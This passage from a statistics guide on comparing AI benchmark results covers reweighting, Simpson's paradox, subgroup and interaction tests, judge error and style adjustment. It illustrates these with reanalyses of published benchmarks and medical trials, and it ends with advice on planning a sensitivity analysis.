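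Most benchmarks count every item equally, so the subjects with the most questions have the most influence on the overall score. An analyst can instead give each subject the same weight, or match the weights to the expected use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings. Such scores assume that performance within a group is the same in deployment as on the benchmark, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds the same assumption into its method. If a hospital's cardiology questions are messier than the benchmark's, no choice of weights will correct for the difference.

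Reweighting can also reduce precision. If the hard items counted for half the score instead of a fifth, the standard error of the overall effect would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 points, because 20 items would determine half the result.

### Simpson's paradox

When both systems answer every item and the score is a plain average, the overall effect lies between the smallest and largest subgroup effects. If one system leads in every subgroup, it therefore also leads overall, and no reweighting of the subgroups would reverse the result.

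This guarantee does not hold if the systems answer different mixes of items. Suppose A answers 80 easy and 20 hard items, while B answers 20 easy and 80 hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% |
| System B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 43% |

B is better on both kinds of item but trails by 33 points overall, because most of its items were hard. This is Simpson's paradox, which Karl Pearson and colleagues described in 1899 and which is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an American job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall. Participants earned more than non-participants both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes on average and were more likely to join, which pulled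 down the participants' average.

Different mixes of easy and hard items can also create a score gap where there is no difference in ability. If B had matched A's 90% on easy items and 20% on hard ones, it would have scored 34% on its own mix, 42 points below A. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists this variant as Yule's association paradox.

The remedy, called post-stratification, is to give easy and hard items the same weights for both systems. With 80% easy items and 20% hard ones, A scores 76% and B scores 82%. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method for a benchmark made by rewriting existing questions in different styles. Some rewrites fail, and the failure rate varies with difficulty, so the surviving questions may be easier than the originals. The researchers group the questions by difficulty and give each group the weight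 it had in the original set. Post-stratification works only if, within each group, the systems answered comparable items.

Unequal mixes occur when a leaderboard combines scores that developers obtained on different subsets, or when some runs crash or time out. In the simulations of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), rankings by simple average became less accurate as the share of missing results and the difficulty gap between items increased. The paper proposes using a statistical model from exam research that estimates item difficulty and system ability together. The simulations show how unequal mixes can distort a ranking, but not how often this happens on real leaderboards.

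Even when systems are tested on the same items, the guarantee depends on the metric. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* that overall accuracy equals the average of its values on single items, which is generally not true of precision, F1 or the translation score BLEU. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, so its denominator is the number of positive answers the system gives. If two programs flagged faulty parts in the same photographs, and the fractions in the table above were correct flags out of all flags, B would have higher precision on both easy and hard photographs but lower precision overall.

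Researchers sometimes use the name for something else. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a case in which an intervention had no visible effect overall but made some forms of bias worse in ambiguous contexts. Teng and Lin treat unequal mixes and effects that differ between groups as separate causes, which can occur together. Common weights fix the first problem but not the second. If A gains 5 points in one half of a benchmark and loses 5 in the other, the overall effect of zero is correct, but the analyst should report the two halves separately.

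### Subgroups that the systems themselves create

An analyst should not divide items by a property of the outputs, such as their length or whether the system refused to answer. The systems affect these properties, so each system may end up with different items in the same subgroup.

Suppose a medical benchmark has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. System A answers all of them and gets 54 easy and 12 hard ones right, for 66%. System B answers all the easy questions and gets 51 right, but declines 30 of the hard ones and gets only 2 of the other 10 right. B is therefore right on 53 of the 70 questions it answers, or 76%. B seems 10 points better when each system is scored only on the questions it answered, although A is more accurate on both the easy questions (90% to 85%) and the hard ones (30% to 20%).

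Restricting the comparison to the 70 questions that both systems answered would give them the same mix of questions. But that set still depends on which questions B answered, and those may be the ones that were easiest for B. The result would describe how the systems compare on questions that B answers, which may interest a user of B but is a different claim from the original.

A clinical trial with 1,200 critically ill patients shows how misleading such subgroups can be. *Is a subgroup effect believable?* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2010) reports that hospital mortality was 37.3% with intensive insulin therapy and 40.0% with conventional therapy, a difference that could easily be chance. The results were very different when the patients were divided by how long they stayed in intensive care.

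| Stay in intensive care | Intensive insulin | Conventional therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than three days | 26.5% died | 18.9% died |
| Three days or more | 43.0% died | 52.5% died |

The insulin therapy seemed to harm short-stay patients and help the others. But it also shortened stays, so some fairly sick patients in the insulin group left early enough to count as short-stay, while similar patients under conventional therapy did not. Within each subgroup, the two treatment groups were therefore no longer comparable. Sun and colleagues consider this flaw alone enough to reject a subgroup claim.

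Grouping answers by length causes the same problem in benchmarks. If model A writes long answers only when a problem is hard and model B always writes long answers, a comparison of long answers includes A's answers to only the hard problems but B's answers to all of them.

Grouping items by difficulty can distort a comparison, because analysts often define hard items as those that some system failed. Suppose two equally good systems, A and B, each pass every item half the time, independently. On the items that A failed, A scores 0% by definition and B scores about 50%. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* reduces this distortion by averaging results over many models to measure difficulty, but the average still includes the models being compared. It is safer to group items by properties that exist before any system runs, such as the subject, the language of the question or the time a human expert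 needs, or to measure difficulty with systems outside the comparison.

### Testing whether subgroup effects differ

Suppose a new model beats an old one by 8 points in mathematics and by 3 points in law, and each gain has a standard error of 3 points. The mathematics gain is statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the law gain is not (p = 0.32). These results don't establish that the improvement is specific to mathematics, because neither p-value tests the difference between the two gains.

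The right calculation is a test of interaction, which Altman and Bland (2003) explain for two independent estimates in *Interaction revisited*. The difference between the gains is 8 − 3 = 5 points, and its standard error is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, which gives a *z* of 1.18 (p = 0.24). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 13.3 points, so the model may have improved more in mathematics, equally in both subjects, or slightly more in law.

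The mistake is common in medicine too. Altman and Bland describe a combined analysis of trials in which hormone replacement therapy reduced fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). The test of interaction gave p = 0.2, so there was no good evidence that the effect depended on age. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments are compatible with the same true effect.

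The opposite mistake is to conclude that two effects are the same because their confidence intervals overlap. Gains of 10 points and 1 point, each with a standard error of 3, have intervals of 4.1 to 15.9 and −4.9 to 6.9. These overlap, but the test of interaction gives a p-value of 0.03.

In the benchmark with 80 easy and 20 hard items, A's lead over B is 35 points larger on the easy items than on the hard ones. The pass counts given earlier yield an interval of 9 to 61 points for this difference (p = 0.008), though this is a rough estimate because there are only 20 hard items. B's overall lead is 2 points, with an interval of about −7 to 11. The evidence that difficulty affects the comparison is therefore much stronger than the evidence that B is better overall.

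Such clear differences are unusual, because a test of interaction needs a lot of data. If an analyst splits a benchmark in half, the standard error of each half's effect is √2 times that of the overall effect, and the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice as large as the overall one. Detecting a difference between subgroups as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many items as detecting the overall effect, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the subgroup effects are equal. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current reporting guideline for clinical trials, recommends reporting the estimated difference and its confidence interval as well as the p-value.

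The formula also assumes that the two estimates are independent. Comparing mathematics with the whole benchmark would violate this assumption because the mathematics items are in both. Comparing groups that share related items, such as several questions about one passage, would also violate it.

Whether an effect differs between subgroups can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of errors. Suppose a new model makes a fifth fewer errors than the old one on every kind of item. Its error rate falls from 10% to 8% on easy items, a gain of 2 points, and from 50% to 40% on hard items, a gain of 10 points. Sun and colleagues recommend relative measures for judging subgroup claims in medicine, since absolute benefits nearly always vary with a patient's initial risk. For benchmarks, an advantage of points is that the subgroup gains, weighted by the number of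 items, average to the overall gain. An analyst who reports a larger point gain on hard items should also report whether the proportional reduction in errors was larger, because easy items may have left less room to improve.

### Testing many subgroups

The more subgroups an analyst tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to differ by chance. If there are no true subgroup differences and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tests is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 43% for 11 tests. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007) give the same warning for ten tests in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*. Simulated trials in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* had at least one false positive about 14% of the time with only three irrelevant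 variables. Under the same assumptions as the formula, testing each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, would produce about three false positives on average.

Chance also exaggerates the most extreme subgroup results. Suppose a system truly leads by 3 points in each of 11 subjects, and each estimate has a standard error of 3. On average, it will appear to lead by almost 8 points in its best subject and trail by almost 2 in its worst. An analyst who looks only at those two subjects could write a convincing but false account of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

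A well-known example of a misleading subgroup result comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, recount that when the investigators divided the patients by astrological sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and clearly beneficial for everyone else. Few people would believe that result, but a chance finding can be hard to dismiss when it has a plausible explanation. An early aspirin trial suggested that the drug prevented strokes in men but not in women, and many doctors withheld it from women for years before later studies failed to confirm the difference.

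The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 11 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0045, which makes true differences harder to detect. Planning the tests in advance does not remove the need for a correction, and Wang and colleagues warn against specifying many subgroup analyses in the belief that it does. Each cut point the analyst tries also counts as a test. Comparing short and long tasks with boundaries at 10, 30 and 60 minutes counts as three tests, even if the analyst reports only the most striking result.

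Subgroups that combine two properties need a further check, because they can stand out simply because two separate effects add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied how language models describe invented people, using 738 pairs of identities such as a religion and a gender. Earlier audits had often reported an interaction, meaning an effect beyond the sum of the two separate ones, when the model's answers about a pair were further from average than its answers about either identity alone. On simulated data with no interactions, this test flagged 66.1 pairs on average. Rahul and colleagues instead compared each pair with the sum of its separate effects and set a threshold that accounted for all 738 tests. Their method flagged 0.09 pairs on average and found 84% of the interactions they planted in other simulated data. It was less reliable when answers were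 rounded to a few categories, as ratings usually are.

The same reasoning applies to hard chemistry questions. Suppose A leads by 4 points overall, 7 on hard questions, and 6 on chemistry questions. If the two effects add up, A should lead by about 9 points (4 + 3 + 2) on hard chemistry questions. That would be the largest lead in the benchmark, but it would not be evidence that A has a strength specific to hard chemistry.

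### False subgroup effects from uneven judge quality

A judge that is more accurate on some kinds of item than others can create a subgroup effect by itself. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by Youden's J. Suppose a new model gains 4 points on both short answers and proofs, and the judge's J is 0.9 on short answers but only 0.5 on proofs. The observed gains are then 3.6 and 2.0 points. The model seems to have improved almost twice as much on short answers, and with enough items the difference would be statistically significant.

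A judge that is more accurate on some subgroups than others can reverse the overall result, even if it treats both systems alike within each subgroup. Suppose half the items are short answers, on which A truly leads by 5 points, and half are proofs, on which A trails by 6. A's true overall effect is −0.5 points. With the same judge, the observed effects are +4.5 on short answers and −3.0 on proofs, which average to +0.75. The judge grades proofs less accurately, so it shrinks the effect on them more, which amounts to giving them less weight.

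Subgroup scores can mislead even when the judge's error rates are the same in every subgroup. Crayton points out that equal error rates bias high and low pass rates by different amounts. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a true gap of 70 percentage points between easy and hard items would appear as 49.

To check whether the judge's quality varies across subgroups, the analyst needs human labels on both systems' outputs from every subgroup. Dividing each observed effect by that subgroup's J would recover the two gains of 4 points but also double the standard error for proofs. The interaction test should use these corrected effects and their wider standard errors. If there are too few labels to estimate J for each subgroup, the analyst can't tell whether a moderate difference between subgroups comes from the systems or from the judge.

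### Criteria for a credible subgroup claim

Medical researchers have spent decades working out when to believe a subgroup effect. *A Consumer's Guide to Subgroup Analyses* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1992) proposed seven criteria, including the size of the difference, its statistical significance and whether the hypothesis came before the analysis. Sun and colleagues added four in 2010. The most developed version is ICEMAN, a rating tool presented in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020). It is based on a survey of 150 publications, expert discussions and tests with 17 users. Its five main questions about a single trial all translate easily to benchmarks.

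| Question | Strongest answer for a trial | Equivalent for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | An earlier protocol states it | A dated plan names the subgroup and the system expected to do better there |
| Does earlier evidence support the effect? | A related trial found it too | Another benchmark or a fresh set of items shows the same pattern |
| Does a test of interaction make chance unlikely? | p is 0.005 or less | The same test, on paired item scores |
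| Did the researchers test few variables? | Three or fewer, or a correction for the number | A count of every way in which the analyst divided the items |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They used the full range of values | The effect as a function of task length, without a split into short and long |

Each question has four possible answers, from definitely reducing credibility to definitely increasing it. One answer of "definitely reducing" usually limits the claim to moderate credibility, and two limit it to low. For a claim with very low credibility, the manual recommends using the overall effect for every subgroup.

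In the invented benchmark, the difference between easy and hard items has a p-value of 0.008, which would get the second-best answer on the third question. But if the analyst had tried a dozen ways of dividing the items without correcting for multiple tests, and had thought of difficulty only after seeing the results, the answers to the first and fourth questions would limit the claim to low credibility.

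Sun and colleagues list two other criteria that belong with these five. The first is whether another property could explain the effect. In an analysis of aspirin and stroke, the drug helped women but not men. The men were generally younger, however, so age might have been the real reason. If A does worse in physics and the physics items are also the hardest, the analyst should compare physics with other subjects at the same level of difficulty. The second criterion is whether the comparison is made within one study. A's leads on two separate benchmarks may differ because of the grader or the agent software, so they are weaker evidence about subject matter than its leads on two parts of the same benchmark. If a benchmark uses an LLM judge, the judge must also grade equally well across the subgroups, a requirement that the medical lists don't include.

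Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and that they don't know how well the ratings predict which effects are real, because medical researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup effects. Replication is much easier for benchmarks, because an analyst can look for subgroup effects in half of the items and test them in the other half without generating new answers.

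The medical criteria also reflect a belief that true subgroup effects are uncommon, at least on a relative scale. This belief may be too sceptical for AI systems. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and those on art and sports. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, but models with different training are likely to have different strengths. For benchmarks, it is often reasonable to expect effects to differ between subjects while still requiring strong evidence before naming the subjects in which a particular model is better.

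## What subgroup reanalyses of benchmarks have found

Most published reanalyses found that changing the mix of items affects scores much more than rankings. The main exception is systems with nearly equal scores. One study shows that a result can hold in every subgroup and still reverse when the researchers run the same systems again.

### A few tasks in METR's suite

In March 2026, METR checked whether its time horizons depend on tasks that anyone can find online. A model might have seen those tasks in training, which would inflate its results. About 15% of the roughly 230 tasks are public. METR recalculated every model's horizon using only its existing attempts at the private ones.

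Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

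A few tasks can have this much influence because not many in the suite are long enough to challenge the best models. METR also gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of its own.

The drop can't establish that Opus 4.6 had memorised public tasks, because leaving those tasks out also removes a whole kind of work, the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve optimising code or models. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in the estimate. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which would include 7 hours. Comparing public and private tasks of the same kind and length would be a better test for memorisation.

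### Items that a benchmark leaves out

Reweighting a benchmark can't restore items that its authors excluded. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten benchmarks and found that at least seven exclude a fifth or more of their source material.

One of these was WN18RR, which tests whether models can fill in missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a database of English. A model might be asked what a sparrow is a kind of. It ranks about 41,000 candidate meanings and does well if "bird" comes near the top. Li restored another 71,000 candidates, most of them rarer, and trained five models and a simple popularity baseline on the full set. Li then scored all six on the same 6,266 test questions, once with only the benchmark's candidates and once with the full set.

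Only one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. With the benchmark's candidates, DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 in AUC, which here is the average share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right one. With the candidates that the benchmark had left out restored, ConvE led by 0.0104. The restored candidates made up 63% of the total on average, and ConvE led by 0.0196 on those alone, so its overall lead is the weighted sum 0.37 × (−0.0057) + 0.63 × 0.0196, or about 0.010.

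Even this reversal is fragile. It disappeared when Li reweighted the restored candidates to have as many links as the benchmark's own candidates. DistMult's original lead was also statistically significant in only two of five training runs, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons.

The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of candidates. Link-prediction researchers usually rank models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position. DistMult led on this measure with both sets of candidates. With only the benchmark's candidates, the two metrics ranked 6 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders.

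Li also proves that a model can lead in mean reciprocal rank on both the original and the restored candidates but trail when the two sets are combined. Suppose model B always ranks one wrong candidate from each set above the right answer. It scores 0.50 on each set and 0.33 on the combined set. Model A ranks nine wrong candidates from one set above the right answer and none from the other, and the set with the nine alternates from question to question. A scores 0.55 on each set but 0.10 on the combined set.

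Li then compared three coding benchmarks with the larger collections they came from. The last column gives the range of order changes in 95% of random subsets of the same size.

| Subset | Tasks kept | Pairs of systems | Pairs that changed order | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |

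All three counts are within the random range, and none of the reversals was statistically significant after allowing for the number of pairs. However, a benchmark of 148 tasks can only establish large reversals, so the subsets may not preserve the true order.

### Items chosen with the help of models

The ranking of systems changed more on MMLU-Pro, whose developers used models to choose the questions. They removed questions from the older MMLU benchmark if more than four of eight models answered them correctly, and later reviewed the rest. Li scored archived answers from 75 systems on all the MMLU questions and on the half that MMLU-Pro kept. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of questions.

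Most of these changes involved systems that scored close to 25% on the kept questions, the score expected from guessing, so their order was largely luck. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the random range of 1 to 8.

The filter also disadvantaged the models used in it. When exactly four of the other seven models answer a question correctly, the filter removes the question if the eighth model is also right and keeps it if that model is wrong. A model's role in the filtering can therefore lower its score on the kept questions but never raise it. The same distortion occurs when an analyst defines hard items as those that one of the compared systems failed.

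Li had archived answers from five of the eight voting models, which scored 1.68 points lower on the kept questions than systems of similar overall ability. The penalty may extend to models descended from the eight. When Li added 79 such models, 36 reversals were statistically significant, and in every one the system that lost its lead was a descendant of Llama 2, a model line that had held four of the eight votes. Li can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the later review, but the pattern is a good reason to publish the names of any models used to filter a benchmark.

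A larger panel reduces the penalty. In simulations on BigCodeBench, a voting model lost 4.1 points with eight voters and 0.4 with 96.

### Near-tied models

Some benchmark questions are easier for one family of models than for another, even when the models are equally able overall. Exam researchers call this differential item functioning (DIF). In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used saved answers from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks to test how much rankings depend on such questions.

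They first estimated how strongly each question favoured some model families over others after allowing for general ability. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the questions with the smallest family differences and weighted them to keep the overall mix the same. To keep models from influencing their own test, they used models from half of the developers to choose the questions and ranked models from the other half. They also made 1,000 random selections of questions of the same size and mix for comparison.

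The table covers pairs of models from different families that were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Changed order on selected questions | Changed order on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
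| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point was almost useless for predicting which model would lead on the selected questions, because the order changed about as often as the 50% expected by chance. WinoGrande was the only benchmark on which the selection made no difference, but even random halves of its questions reversed the order of a third of the nearly tied pairs of models.

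The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is one minus twice the share of pairs that change order. If 5% of all pairs are near ties and half of those reverse, tau is still 0.95. Rank correlation can therefore be high even when the order of every close pair is completely uncertain.

The selected questions aren't necessarily fairer than the originals. A question that favours Qwen models may test something they are really better at, and no family consistently gained from the selection. In four of the benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often on the selected questions than on random ones, so differences between families explain only part of the result.

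### Subgroups that differ mainly in difficulty

In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 chatbots as emotional companions. Each held 500 conversations with simulated users in English and 500 in Chinese. The researchers divided the conversations by situation, such as grief or trouble at work, and by the user's attachment style and emotional needs, for a total of 24 subgroups.

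On a ten-point scale, average scores differed by 0.57 points between the easiest and hardest situations in English and by 0.88 in Chinese. Chatbots generally did better when users wanted to share an emotion than when they had a practical problem. But the ranking of chatbots within each subgroup was close to the overall ranking, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.996 and a median of 0.95. The three lowest correlations came from subgroups with only 20 to 24 users, so they are probably due to noise.

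These correlations somewhat overstate the stability because each subgroup is also part of the overall ranking. One subgroup contains 313 of the 500 users, so its ranking could hardly have differed much from the overall one. Comparing each subgroup with the remaining users would be a stricter test. The chatbots' scores also varied widely, from 4.3 to 8.3 in English, while the top three were within 0.06 points of each other and statistically tied.

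A single LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced all the scores in this analysis, and the study has no human ratings to compare them with. If the judge favoured one chatbot's style in every kind of conversation, the ranking would look equally stable.

### Language and culture

*CompanionBench* produced similar rankings in its two languages, with a correlation of 0.95. Knowledge tests are more sensitive to language and culture. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 models to compare machine-translated versions of MMLU with tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

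One reanalysis first split the translated questions into those that require cultural or regional knowledge and those that don't. The models ranked similarly on both groups, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94, which might suggest that cultural content hardly affects the ranking. Results from the tests written in the local languages complicate that conclusion.

| Local test | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU |
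|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 |
| Estonian exam questions (a smaller set) | 0.72 |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 |

Translated MMLU was a good substitute for tests of school and professional knowledge, but a poor one for tests of facts about Sweden. The translated score added no significant information about a model's knowledge of those facts beyond what its size and Swedish reading ability already provided. MMLU has few questions about Swedish people and events, so reweighting its subgroups could not have shown how well models know them.

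Cultural content doesn't fully explain the differences. About 95% of the Danish questions require local knowledge, yet models still ranked similarly on them and on translated MMLU. The Swedish facts test is also the only one that isn't multiple choice, so its format may partly explain the low correlation.

Translation can also change the questions themselves. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for questions that are easier or harder in another language than a model's overall ability in that language would predict. On average, these made up 48% of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% of MMLU. In Swahili, they made up 63% and 69%.

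A gap between a model's English and Swahili scores may partly reflect changes to the questions in translation. Comparing two models on the same Swahili questions avoids that problem, although a bad translation could still affect one model more than the other.

### Why agreement among subgroups is not replication

*Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (Al Hamidi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI agents that answer questions about videos, Static-SAGE and Dynamic-SAGE. Both used GPT-4o and the same six basic tools for tasks such as transcribing speech or finding an event in a video. Dynamic-SAGE also had five ready-made combinations of those tools.

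Both agents answered the same 1,283 questions twice, with the same prompts and settings. Dynamic-SAGE led by 7.33 points in the first run (95% interval 4.83 to 9.90) and trailed by 4.05 in the second (1.79 to 6.39). Both intervals exclude zero, so either run would have looked conclusive on its own.

A subgroup analysis would not have raised any doubts. The table gives Dynamic-SAGE's lead in percentage points.

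| Subgroup | Questions | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 586 | +5.29 | −3.24 |
| Open-ended | 697 | +9.04 | −4.73 |
| Visual | 932 | +8.91 | −4.61 |
| Verbal | 75 | +2.67 | −1.33 |
| Visual and verbal | 276 | +3.26 | −2.90 |
| Easy | 385 | +4.68 | −3.90 |
| Medium | 322 | +6.72 | −4.60 |
| Hard | 526 | +9.39 | −3.64 |
| Very hard | 50 | +10.00 | −6.00 |
| Short videos | 681 | +5.14 | −1.62 |
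| Long videos | 602 | +9.80 | −6.76 |

A researcher could have concluded from the first run that Dynamic-SAGE was better on every question type, at every difficulty level and for both video lengths, and concluded the opposite from the second run.

The 11 subgroups come from dividing the same answers in four ways, so they are not 11 independent confirmations. Within each division, the weighted average of the subgroups has to equal the overall effect, so if the overall lead is large, most subgroups will share it. Some of the agreement also rests on very few answers. Dynamic-SAGE led on verbal questions by a net two questions in the first run and trailed by one in the second.

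More importantly, anything that affects a whole run affects all its subgroups. The observed effect in a subgroup has three parts:

observed effect = true effect + shift common to the run + sampling error

Adding questions reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the common shift. Detecting that shift requires another run, because it is present in every subgroup and comparing them can't reveal it.

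The effect changed by 11.38 points between the two runs, with Static-SAGE gaining 4.75 points and Dynamic-SAGE losing 6.63. If each answer had varied independently, chance would usually have moved the effect by less than 3.5 points, so something must have affected many answers at once. Al Hamidi and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they note that the company hosting GPT-4o may have changed how it served the model, and that the agents used web search, whose results change over time.

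Re-grading the stored outputs, like reanalyzing them by subgroup, would not have revealed the problem. Judges from four model families all scored Dynamic-SAGE 5.2 to 7.3 points ahead in the first run and 3.5 to 4.3 points behind in the second.

The study's two runs of one pair of agents are too few to show how often such reversals happen or which agent is better. Agents that search the web and choose their own next steps are probably more prone to reversals than models that answer a question directly, because one different search result can change every later step.

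### Adjusting for length and style

Some leaderboards adjust for the length or formatting of answers. Like subgroup reanalysis, this adjustment reuses the existing outputs, but it estimates how the systems would compare if their answers were similar in style.

AlpacaEval introduced a well-known correction for answer length in 2024. Its LLM judge tended to favour longer answers, so its developers fitted a statistical model of how the judge's preferences depended on length. They used the model to estimate what each system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

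LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, applied a similar idea to human votes. Its adjustment covers length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form, the model is:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style effect × style difference

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

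After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the Arena rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and Li added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the style adjustment. Style adjustment has since become common. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in the method for another leaderboard based on users' preferences. A recent support thread, *Text style control is out of sync*, shows that Arena staff still maintain a style-controlled dataset for the text leaderboard. But one adjustment may not suit every task. LMArena switched its search leaderboard to unadjusted scores in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there,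 according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Adjusting for length can remove either bias or credit for real quality, depending on why voters preferred the longer answers. Suppose model A explains every step of a mathematics problem, model B gives only the result, and students vote for A because the steps help them. The regression attributes some of A's wins to length, so the adjusted ranking takes away credit that A deserved. But if A's extra words only repeat the question, and students vote for A because a long answer looks more thorough, the adjustment removes an undeserved advantage.

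The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases, so the regression can't distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for sentiment, since a positive tone may be correlated with better answers. The same caution applies to dividing items by any property of the outputs.

The padding test for verbosity bias can separate the two explanations for both voters and LLM judges. The evaluator can then base the adjustment on the measured preference for padded answers rather than on an estimate from ordinary votes, where longer answers may also be better.

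The right ranking to use also depends on the claim. The unadjusted ranking is better evidence of which chatbot people prefer overall, including its length and formatting. A developer who wants to know whether a new model's answers have better content or are just longer also needs the adjusted ranking. A large gap between the two rankings is a reason to read some of the answers.

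## How to plan and report a sensitivity analysis

An evaluator with three judges, two rules for unreadable verdicts and four ways of weighting the items can produce 24 versions of one benchmark result. A sensitivity analysis compares these versions to see whether the conclusion holds. It needs a plan made in advance, because someone who has already seen all 24 results can easily pick a few that support the main conclusion and call them a robustness check.

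Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its AI assistant is better than the current one. Both versions have answered the same 2,000 items, half on coding and half on writing, and an LLM judge passes or fails each answer.

### Planning the analysis

The company should first write down its claim and the result that would overturn it. The claim should specify the items, the measure and the direction, as in "With coding and writing weighted equally, the new version passes more items than the current one." "The new version is better" is too vague to test. If switching is only worthwhile for a gain of at least 2 points, the claim should include that figure. An alternative analysis would then contradict the claim if its whole confidence interval lay below 2 points, while an interval from −1 to 4 would be inconclusive.

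The next step is to choose the alternatives. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a social science standard that alternatives should be "theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant". For a benchmark, a practical test is whether the evaluator would have accepted the alternative as the main method before seeing any results.

A change of judge model usually belongs in a sensitivity analysis. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the prompt, the rating scale and the model, and found that the model caused the most variation on both tasks. When the judges classified answers as accurate or inaccurate, they were right 96.5% of the time on average, but switching models still changed their leniency by up to 56 percentage points.

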